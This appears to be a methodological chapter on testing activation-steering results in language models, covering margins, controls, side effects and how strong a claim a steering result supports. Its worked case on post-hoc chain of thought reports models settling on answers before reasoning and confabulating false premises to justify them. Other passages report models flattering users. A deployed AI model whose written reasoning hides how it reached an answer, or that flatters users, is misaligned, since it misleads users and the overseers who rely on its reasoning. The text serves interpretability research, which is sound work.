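A margin can still mislead when the intervention damages the model. If the model gives the desired answer a probability of 2% and the other answer 98%, the margin is −3.89. An intervention that scrambles the model until both answers are equally likely raises the margin to 0, which looks like a large success. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the probability of each answer separately. Checking whether the margin rises above zero also helps, because scrambling alone should not push it that far.

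### Dose-response curves and steering in both directions

Running the experiment at several strengths gives a dose-response curve. Bigelow and colleagues worked out what its shape should be if the model stores the concept along a straight direction: each unit of α adds a constant to the log-odds, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as whether it would say a statement typical of a psychopath, and they also varied the number N of example answers in the prompt. Their model is

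log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−δ)

where a is the effect of one unit of steering, b is the starting point, and γ and δ describe how much the examples help. After fitting these four numbers, they predicted behaviour at strengths they had left out, and the predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and it held only within limits, up to α = ±3 for three of the personas and ±1.5 for two others. In one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

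When a steering effect changes linearly with steering strength, the slope summarizes the whole curve. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reported slopes only when they were positive and a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope for respect for authority was less than a fifth of the slope for care. A comparison at a single strength would have depended on which strength the researchers picked.

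Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that as steering strength increases, most tokens linked to the concept rise in probability, peak and then fall as a few others become dominant, while the concept as a whole generally keeps appearing more often. Steering can therefore be working even when the probability of one related word falls.

Steering in both directions helps to separate the concept from damage. If the direction carries the concept, reversing α should reverse the effect, whereas damage tends to change the output in a similar way whichever way the researcher pushes. Let E(α) be the change in the margin at strength α. It splits into two parts:

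reversing part = [E(α) − E(−α)] / 2

shared part = [E(α) + E(−α)] / 2

If E(2) = 1.6 and E(−2) = −1.2, the reversing part is 1.4 and the shared part is 0.2, so nearly all of the effect reverses when the steering direction does. The split works less well on percentages, because an answer that starts at 98% can rise by at most 2 points.

### A worked case: answers formed before the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader may take this text to be a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked whether the model already had its answer before the reasoning began.

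The experiment used Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. Each task had 500 training and 500 test questions. The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was B, so the direction could not simply stand for a letter.

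For each model and task, they took the activations at the colon ending "Let's think step by step:", just before the model wrote anything. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes". They used the resulting direction as a probe, scoring each test question by the angle between its activation and the direction. The table shows results averaged over the five models. AUC is the AUROC measure from the previous section, on which guessing scores 0.5.

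| Task | Gain in accuracy from writing out reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Sports plausibility | 9.4 points | 0.910 |

The probe's AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lowest on logical deduction, where models often need the written steps to find the answer. But the AUC is only weakly related to how much reasoning helps, since reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the AUC was far higher.

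The researchers also replaced the reasoning text with dots, which changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a small mistake changed 52% to 78% of the answers on anachronisms. The models could usually produce the same answer without their reasoning, but on some tasks flawed reasoning changed their answers.

The probe results don't show whether the early signal influences the answer. For example, a model asked about an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima could detect the anachronism immediately and still base its answer on what it later writes. To test this, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had correctly answered "yes" and steered it towards "no", then did the reverse, with strengths from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. They added the vector at the layer where the probe performed best, at every token the model wrote. As a control,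 they steered by the same amount in a random direction perpendicular to the probe's.

In every combination, the probe direction flipped more answers than the control, usually by a substantial margin. The control's flip rate generally levelled off around 50%, which is what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question, so large random pushes probably left the models unable to reason about the question. The gap was widest in the two largest models because random pushes flipped fewer answers there, while the probe direction was no more powerful than in the smaller models. At high strengths, more and more answers became unusable, which ended most of the sweeps before they reached 20.

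The steered models' written reasoning is also evidence. In one case, the unsteered model wrote a true statement and answered a sports question correctly. When steered towards "yes" with α = 8, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and its answer flipped. Cox and colleagues call this use of a false premise to support the new answer confabulation. In other outputs, the premises stayed true but the conclusion was wrong. For example, a model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. A third group of outputs had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them.

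Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort the flipped answers into these groups. In a random sample of 200, it put 47 under confabulation, 40 under true premises with a wrong conclusion, and 108 in the group with both faults. It labeled the remaining 5 sound, which must be a mistake because all the answers were wrong. It gave the same label on a second pass 81.5% of the time.

Cox and colleagues argue that a model needs working reasoning to invent a premise that fits its answer, so confabulation is evidence against a general breakdown. They also argue that when the premises stay true and the answer changes anyway, the written reasoning can't have changed it. Both arguments are fair for the cases they cover, but more than half of the sample had both faults. Their share grew with α, so some of the flips at high strengths probably came from damage.

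The vector was still present when the model wrote its final answer, so it may have acted partly on that last choice. Stopping the steering just before the answer phrase would separate this effect from any earlier one, a test Cox and colleagues leave to later work. They conclude that the direction is causal and available before the reasoning starts, but they do not claim that steering changes an early decision. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* found similar confabulation in three model families, but less reliance on an answer formed in advance when questions needed step-by-step mathematics.

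### Choosing where to steer by causal effect

Cox and colleagues steered where their probe was most accurate. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested whether this is a good way to choose where to steer. They compared attention heads picked by a probe with heads picked by a method they call Generative Causal Mediation.

The method starts with a pair of prompts, such as "What is time?" with an instruction to answer in prose or in verse, and records the model's response to each. The researchers then run the model on the prose prompt, but copy in the output that one head produced on the verse prompt. They score the head by

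effect = log p(verse response) − log p(prose response)

This is the log-odds margin applied to whole responses, where a response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. A head scores highly if patching it alone makes the verse response more likely relative to the prose one. The researchers average each head's score over 50 pairs, then steer the highest-scoring heads.

The experiments tested three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters on three goals, which were to make the model refuse, flatter less, and write in verse. Each goal was tested with three steering methods and 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. The average success rate was 0.40 for heads chosen by patching, 0.34 for heads chosen by probes, and 0.27 for random heads. With difference-of-means steering alone, the averages were about 0.51, 0.37 and 0.32. These averages include many poor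 settings, so they show how well each choice of heads works across settings and understate the best results.

Heads chosen by probes steered better in some comparisons. When steering replaced a head's output with its average on the contrasting prompts, probe-chosen heads made Qwen-14B write verse with a success rate of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for heads chosen by patching. Heads chosen by setting their output to zero, which is also a causal test, did badly overall, at 0.26. This is probably because zeroing a head tests whether the model depends on it, while steering requires heads that can produce the concept.

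Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that choosing heads carefully was sometimes unnecessary. Steering all heads at once worked equally well on some models and tasks, and steering a random 3% of heads could reduce flattery every time on the original prompts. On new datasets, the success rate fell to 10–30% for flattery and ranged from 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they matched a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than ablating the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe list. The probe gave weight to both kinds of feature, and the two kinds could not be distinguished from its weights alone.

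### What a predicted change rules out

The tense probes in the previous section showed that a probe can be accurate whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects. Steering can distinguish the two cases, because steering along the probe's direction should move the margin more than steering along a control direction only if the model uses that information.

Suppose a tester thinks the predicted shift in answer probabilities has an 80% chance of appearing if the model uses the signal and a 5% chance if it does not. Seeing the shift then multiplies the odds that the model uses the signal by 16. An accurate probe shows only a correlation and leaves those odds unchanged, so the shift is stronger evidence.

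*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a case where a model's activations contained the expected signal but the predicted change did not occur. People tend to take more risks after a loss that is still open than after one they have settled. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction built from 756 pairs of prompts separated open outcomes from settled ones, including in newly written prompts. The model wagered 84 Swiss francs more for each standard deviation its activations lay further along this direction. After controlling for differences between the prompts, such as topic and amount, the increase was only 5 francs, which could easily be due to chance.

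Steering along the direction at +50 raised the average wager by 7 francs, and steering at −50 raised it by 12. The typical wager did not change. By the split above, the shared part is about 9.5 francs and the reversing part only about −2.3, so these results don't suggest that the direction controls risk. When the researchers instead asked the model to label outcomes as open or settled, steering at +100 raised the share it called settled from 14% to 20%, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12%. The direction may have slightly influenced how the model described the situation, but there was no reliable evidence that the model used it to decide how much to bet.

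A null result like this is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the researcher may have steered at the wrong layer or position, or another component may have compensated. Cox and colleagues faced this uncertainty when they repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. On anachronisms, the probe's AUC was again above 0.9, but steering along its direction flipped hardly more answers than the control. They suspect that this model relies more on the reasoning it writes, but acknowledge that their steering method may not work on it.

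## Controls for a steering effect

Steering may move a model's answers in the predicted direction even if the hypothesis is false. Any disturbance of the same size might have moved them, or the vector might push the model towards the letter C regardless of the text of option C. A control is a further experiment whose result should differ depending on whether the hypothesis or one of these rival explanations is correct.

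### Disturbance of any kind

The simplest alternative explanation for a steering effect is that any vector of the same size would produce it. To test this, researchers add a random vector of the same length as the tested one, at the same place and with the same strength. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran this control on Qwen 3.5-2B. When steering from English to Chinese, the tested direction raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random direction. When steering from Chinese to English, the tested direction cut the share from 0.890 to 0.001, while a random direction left it at 0.866, so the vector's size can't explain such a complete switch.

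A random vector of the same length as the steering vector is an imperfect control, and its weaknesses matter more when the steering effect is small, as most are. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses. Two vectors of the same length can also disrupt a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

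A stricter control matches the random direction on how much it disrupts unrelated outputs. Researchers measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before steering, p, and after it, q:

KL = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

The divergence is 0 if steering changes nothing. If steering turns a 50/50 choice between two tokens into 70/30, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.09. The researcher measures the divergence on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour, then rescales the random direction until it causes the same divergence as the tested vector. When steering is weak, the divergence grows with the square of the steering strength, so a random direction that causes a quarter of the divergence at equal length has to be made twice as long.

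Any vector built from the same prompts by the same procedure might have this effect, and neither control tests for that. Researchers test for it by shuffling labels. When the prompts come in matched pairs, a difference-of-means vector is the average difference in activations within pairs. For each pair, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the two labels, then averages as before. The new vector comes from the same activations but has no consistent link to the concept.

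Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used all three controls on four models and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and making up facts. Raj chose each layer and strength on validation data, then kept them fixed and used new questions to measure how far steering moved the probability of the behaviour in the intended direction. The mean shift over 109 steering settings was 12.4 percentage points. None of the three controls averaged more than 0.5 percentage points.

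These averages make the controls look weaker than they were. A random direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite, so if reversing a direction reverses its effect, large effects cancel out in the average. Raj also compared each tested vector with individual control directions, 20 of each kind. The tested vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for norm-matched directions in 96% of settings, for disruption-matched directions in 84%, and for label-shuffled vectors in 72%. In the other 28%, at least one label-shuffled vector did as well as the tested vector.

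Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain how a shuffled vector can do so well. Suppose every pair of prompts had exactly the same difference, d. Shuffling would only change how many copies of d and −d go into the average, so after rescaling the result would always be d or −d. The control would be the tested vector itself, reversed half of the time. Real pairs differ from each other, so the overlap is only partial. One can measure it by the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If u is the tested direction scaled to length 1 and dᵢ is the difference for pair i, the standard deviation of the cosine between shuffled vectors and the tested one is approximately

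A = (root mean square of dᵢ · u) / (root mean square length of dᵢ)

The number of pairs drops out of this formula, so collecting more of them doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap.

Luo and colleagues' main test used a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B flatter its users less. The value of A was 0.61, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.58, and a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the tested vector. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the tested vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. If a vector's effect is no larger than those of its shuffled versions, the reason may therefore be that some of them are nearly identical to it, so they recommend reporting the cosines.

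All directions in this test were matched on disruption. Random directions still moved the margin between the two answers by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the tested vector's 4.23. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the tested vector produced 73% of its effect. Reversing the tested vector moved the margin by −3.90, so the direction clearly matters, but many other directions would have worked nearly as well. The test covered one behaviour at one layer of one model.

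Steering along a random direction can also reduce the behaviour being targeted. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B as it wrote long stories, using a probe's direction for social events, which change the relationships between characters. At strength 16, steering towards social events raised their share by 17.13 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24.36. A random direction lowered it by 6.58 points at the same strength and by 7.81 at strength 32.

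Compared with the random direction instead of no steering, the two effects at strength 16 are +23.70 and −17.78. Both keep the intended sign, but promoting social events now looks easier than suppressing them instead of harder. The experiment used only one random direction, so it doesn't show whether its 6.58-point drop is typical. A tester needs many random directions to see how much their effects vary.

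### The judgement or the answer letter

A vector can pass all of these controls and still represent the wrong concept. Many steering experiments use multiple-choice questions, and if "expected" is always option C in the prompts used to build a vector, the vector may represent "expected", "C", or a mixture of the two. It would beat random directions in all three cases.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. For cooking food on a boat, the label is "expected" if the person is the chef and "taboo" if the person is the engineer. To build a vector from taboo to expected, they asked a model to classify pairs of such cases with A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected. They recorded the activation just before the answer and subtracted the average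 for taboo cases from the average for expected ones. The resulting vector can reflect how the model represents the behaviour's acceptability, but also whether it is about to write C or A.

They then kept the vector, layer, position and strength fixed, and changed only the letters on new questions. In one version, A = expected, B = taboo and C = normal. If the vector carries the judgement, steering should now favour A over B. If it carries the letter, steering should still favour C over A, even though C now means normal. Each prediction has its own log-odds margin:

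letter effect = change in [log p(C) − log p(A)]

meaning effect = change in [log p(A) − log p(B)]

With the original letters, both margins equal log p(C) − log p(A), so an ordinary test can't distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers repeated this for three vectors (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length. The table shows the averages.

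| Meaning of A / B / C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the letters from the example, steering still moved the model towards the original letter by 3.00, but the margin for the intended judgement fell by 0.33. Someone who tested only the original letters would have seen an effect of 4.63 and could have reported that the vector controls social judgement.

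The vectors probably also carried some meaning. If steering had only raised log p(C) by 1.5 and lowered log p(A) by 1.5, the letter effect in the example would have been 3.00 and the meaning effect −1.5. The observed meaning effect was higher, at −0.33, which suggests that part of the steering effect depended on the judgement rather than the letter.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the new letters had confused the models. The letter effect remained larger than the meaning effect on questions that the unsteered models answered correctly under all six assignments. In another test, they changed the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the option's letter more than its row in every model. It was much weaker with the new symbols. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with numbers. Qwen2.5-7B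 was an exception in this larger test because its meaning effect (2.20) was larger than its letter effect (1.55).

The choice of layer made a large difference to both effects. The researchers gave the vectors the same length at every depth and measured effects as differences in probability. Halfway through the models, the letter effect averaged 0.065 over the five reassignments, and the meaning effect was 0.126. Three-quarters of the way through, the letter effect was 0.215 and the meaning effect was −0.021. The letter effect almost disappeared when the researchers built the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options.

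They then looked for the part of the vector responsible for the letter effect. Using gradients, they found a small set of directions that most strongly change the logits of the answer letters, and split the vector into a component along those directions and a remainder. The component had 15.4% of the vector's squared norm but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder kept only 1.0%. Removing the component did not increase the meaning effect, so this method does not turn a letter vector into a judgement vector.

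The result was the opposite on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that the models had to rate as bad, ok or good. The meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect under all five reassignments. The choice of layers may partly explain this, because the researchers steered three of the four models near their middle layers in this test. They also used a different steering strength and pairs of actions that differed in more than one detail. The test shows that steering can follow meaning, but the dataset may not be the reason the results differed.

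A claim about how a model writes needs a test on open-ended answers as well as a control that reassigns the answer letters. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors for three behaviours in two Llama 2 models, on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The refusal vector greatly increased the margin for refusing in multiple choice but did not make the models refuse more in open-ended answers (−0.13 on a ten-point scale, within the range of chance). The flattery vector lowered the multiple-choice margin by 0.48 but raised flattery in open-ended answers by 1.11 points. Only the vector for making up facts had the intended effect in both tests.

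Raj also found gaps between the two formats, though for different behaviours. On a scale from 0 to 4, flattery in open-ended answers rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For made-up facts, the score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, which looks more like damage to the model than control of the behaviour. A language model scored the answers, and Raj did not check its scores against human ratings.

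A vector can also change the model's behavior more broadly than the researcher intended. A vector against flattery, for instance, might make the model contradict the user even when the user is right. Luo and colleagues tested for this with pairs of prompts, one in which the user was wrong about a fact and one in which the user was right. They used two models and two ways of scoring prepared answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right. The exception was Qwen3-14B on one of the two scores.

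When people rated freely written answers, the models' ranking reversed. Steering raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate of correct facts by 17.2 percentage points when the user was wrong and did no apparent harm when the user was right. Qwen's rate rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

### Side effects

Steering can produce the target behaviour while damaging the rest of the model's work. Srivastav measured both on 200 school science questions:

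| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Strong steering looks best if language is the only measure. With moderate steering, most of the lost accuracy came from badly formatted answers, since 92.5% of the valid answers were correct. Srivastav also found that strong steering in late layers often produced repetitive text, which can still get a nearly perfect language score.

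Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 different traits and styles. As steering strength increased, the target trait grew stronger and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when the model was prompted instead.

A researcher can set a limit on damage before choosing the steering strength. Raj allowed losses of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three benchmarks covering general knowledge, science and common sense. For each limit, Raj picked the strength with the largest behavioural effect and tested it unchanged on new questions. Only 9 of 24 settings met the 1-point limit and still changed the behaviour, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still had the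 intended effect, so most failures came from exceeding the limit. Some failures may reflect measurement uncertainty, because a setting had to meet the limit even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval.

Other abilities still declined under settings chosen to meet the 3-point limit on three benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, although the test used only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.63%. A capability test is therefore more convincing when it includes abilities that the researcher didn't use to choose the steering strength.

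Damage can also be hard to see in a single score. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures "steering efficiency", the change in the target probability divided by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts. A vector with twice the probability change and four times the KL divergence of another is half as efficient.

Steering can change concepts other than its target even when it leaves general ability intact. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with sentences labelled for four properties: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by correlations, most features tracked only one concept.

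The researchers then steered the feature that correlated best with each concept and used probes on the model's final layer to measure what had changed. They defined

selectivity = |change in the target concept| / Σ |changes in unrelated concepts|

where each change is in log-odds. If steering raises positive sentiment by 2 and changes two unrelated concepts by 1 and −3, selectivity is 2 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and autoencoders. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "science", so a typical side effect at that level is roughly half as large as the intended one. Some individual features were much more selective.

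Independence, which measures whether other concepts' features change the target, was also low on average. Yet the effect of steering two features together almost exactly equaled the sum of their separate effects. The features didn't interfere with each other, but each one affected several concepts. Showing that two features occupy separate parts of activation space therefore doesn't show that a researcher can steer one concept alone.

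This was a demanding test, because the researchers set each feature to five times its highest normal activation and chose features by correlation, which often picks features that steer poorly. But side effects also appeared in the stories Jung and colleagues studied. At strength 16, steering towards social events lowered the share of events involving a change inside a character by 6.97 percentage points and the share involving a change in the outside world by 9.76 points. An event could have several labels, so more social events did not automatically mean fewer of the others.

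### Averages that hide reversals

Even a selective vector may work on only some questions. The invented example below shows the margin for the desired answer on six questions before and after steering.

| Question | Letter of desired answer | Margin before | Margin after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | −1.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | 2.9 | +2.4 |
| 3 | B | −0.4 | 1.7 | +2.1 |
| 4 | A | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
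| 5 | A | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 6 | A | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |

The average change is +0.83, but steering made the desired answer less likely on half of the questions, and on question 4 it turned a desired answer into an undesired one. A push towards the letter B may explain this. The average change is +2.50 when the desired answer is B and −0.83 when it is A. A push of 0.83 towards the behaviour and 1.67 towards B would produce both averages. Because A and B are the desired answer equally often, the push towards B cancels out in the overall average, but it still affects every answer.

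Tan, Chanin and colleagues found this kind of pattern in real models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They tested steering on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about personality, opinions and AI risk. For each question, they measured the margin at seven steering strengths and fitted a line. In several datasets, almost half of the slopes were negative, which means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect for those questions.

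The models were often easier to steer when the desired answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" instead of "No", even though the researchers had randomised the answer letters when they built the vectors. The preferred letter varied between datasets. These biases explained much of the variation in how easily the models were steered in some datasets, but little of it in others.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared steering vectors built from several kinds of prompt. All of them raised the average margin, but the margin fell on 29% to 43% of questions. In the six datasets hardest to steer, it fell on about half.

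The effect of steering can also depend on the model's answer before steering. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that steering with a difference of means often harmed examples that already showed the target behaviour. According to the paper, such a vector captures the change from undesired examples to desired ones, and nothing in its construction ensures that it is harmless when the model already shows the behaviour. Reporting results separately for questions where the model did and did not show the behaviour before steering would reveal this harm.

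The short post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes the same problem outside steering. A sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, but it mattered for only one ordering of the names. The author recommends reporting the variance along with the average, and checking how much of the variance a suspected factor explains. If many factors are tried until one fits, some factor will seem to explain the variance by chance.

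### Behaviours that resist steering

Some behaviours hardly respond to steering. Tan and colleagues found many such behaviours in their 40 datasets, and largely the same ones were hard to steer in both models they tested. They suggest that the datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, that the models may not store the behaviour along a straight direction, or that one label may cover several behaviours that the model treats separately.

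*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is less reliable when the activation differences within training pairs point in inconsistent directions, and that variation in the size of those differences matters much less. A tester can check how consistent the directions are before steering by computing the cosines between the differences.

In other cases, the activations contain the concept but steering at that layer doesn't favour the right output tokens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found groups of concepts for which steering worked only in late layers. The effect depended on which tokens the vector promotes when the model converts activations into logits. But Gao and colleagues found that late layers are also where vectors tend to carry the answer letter, so choosing the layer with the largest effect could favour vectors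 that promote an answer token over vectors that change a judgement.

How steering compares with prompting also depends on the type of behaviour. Bas and Novak scored answers from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the target trait. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting the same model scored 87.9. On imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a tendency the model already has but is less effective at supplying the specific knowledge an imitation needs.

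A direction that detects a concept well may steer the model in an unexpected way. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in attention head outputs that are more active when a concept is present, but adding them makes the model express the concept less. In a pilot experiment, Jung and colleagues predicted social events even better in Gemma than in OLMo, yet steering Gemma in either direction reduced these events at higher strengths and often ruined the text. A tester who tried only negative steering would have seen the predicted drop and missed the problem.

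### Controls to look for

Few studies include every control, and the ones that matter most depend on the claim. A reader can look for:

- many random directions, matched on length and preferably also on disruption, with the range of their effects as well as the average;
- vectors built from shuffled labels, with their cosines to the tested vector;
- results in both steering directions;
- the same vector tested with reassigned answer letters, and on open-ended answers if the claim is about what the model writes;
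- cases in which the desired behaviour and its likeliest imitation require different answers, such as a user who is right;
- the share of unusable outputs, and a capability test that played no part in choosing the strength;
- effects on several unrelated concepts;
- the share of questions that moved the wrong way, broken down by answer letter and starting answer.

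## Deciding how strong a claim the steering result supports

Suppose a steering vector for refusal has passed its controls. It makes the model refuse more often on new prompts, reversing it makes the model refuse less often, and random vectors of the same length do little. Joshi and colleagues think this evidence supports the claim that the vector increases refusals, but not the claim that the model represents refusal along that vector. They call such a vector a control handle. The second claim needs more evidence because the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the steered model may reach its answer through a process it doesn't normally use.

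### Four claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This edit changes the answer | Runs with and without the edit, on new prompts | Whether any disturbance of that size would do the same |
| The effect is specific to this direction | Many other directions, matched on length and preferably on disruption | Whether the model ever uses the direction on its own |
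| The model itself uses this direction | Activations vary along it on ordinary prompts, and changes of that natural size move the answer | Which variable the direction carries |
| Later computation treats the edited value as the proposed variable | The tester changes what comes after the edit, and the result changes as the variable's rule predicts | Whether this holds for other prompts and models |

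Specificity doesn't settle what a direction stands for. The vectors that turned out to carry an answer letter had also beaten random directions.

A running total illustrates the last claim. Suppose a model has just written "3", and a tester edits the activation at that token to try to make it represent 5. If this works, the model should write 7 when the next instruction is "add 2" and 10 when it is "double it". An edit that only pushes the output towards 7 would produce 7 in both cases, so a tester who always used "add 2" could not distinguish it from an edit that changed the total to 5.

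The same idea applies to the Dallas prompt from the first section, where replacing the "Texas" components with "California" ones changed the answer to Sacramento. If those components represent a state, the same replacement on a prompt about the state's largest city should change the answer to Los Angeles.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering test usually measures outputs, and many vectors can affect the outputs in the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for this. When steering is weak, the change in the outputs is approximately

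change in outputs ≈ αJv

where v is the steering vector and α is its strength. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output per unit change in each entry of the activation. Suppose there is a vector n for which Jn = 0, so that adding a little of n changes no output. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n has the same effect as v in this approximation. The same is true of v + 2n, v − 5n and infinitely many others. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available data can't single out its value, and here the outputs can't single out v.

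For a two-dimensional example, suppose the only output is the margin between two answers, and J = (3, 1). The vector v = (1, 1) raises the margin by 3 + 1 = 4 per unit of strength. The vector n = (1, −3) changes it by 3 − 3 = 0. Their sum, (2, −2), also raises the margin by 6 − 2 = 4, but v and v + n are perpendicular, so someone comparing their directions would think they were unrelated.

The argument holds only for small changes. Suppose the true change in the margin is 3a + b + a², where a and b are the changes in the two coordinates. At strength 0.1, v raises the margin by 0.41 and v + n raises it by 0.44. At strength 1, the increases are 5 and 8, so a tester could easily tell the vectors apart.

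J also depends on the prompt. If another prompt has J = (1, 1), then v raises the margin by 2 and v + n doesn't change it. The two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if Jn = 0 on every prompt. Testing more varied prompts therefore rules out more of the alternatives.

Measuring more outputs also helps. If a tester measures a single margin and the activation has 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions have no first-order effect on that margin. But a model's vocabulary usually has more tokens than its activation has numbers, so a tester who measures every logit might find that every direction has a first-order effect on at least one of them.

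Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many near-equivalent vectors in practice because they think only a few dimensions matter to the output. As evidence, they report that activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But the directions in which activations varied little across their 200 prompts may not be the directions that have little effect on the output, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether the two coincide.

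Their main experiment steered this model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, such as formality and politeness. They added random vectors perpendicular to v and scored the resulting text with classifiers. They then compared the scores with those from steering with v alone, using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Cohen's d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, both below 0.2, the level under which they treat a difference as negligible.

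The steering result is weak evidence for the theory, because v + n still contains all of v, and adding n did change the outputs. When n was as long as v, it moved the logits by 54% to 84% as much as steering with v did in Llama, and by 85% to 105% as much in Qwen. The trait classifiers didn't detect the difference, but the added vectors were far from satisfying Jn = 0.

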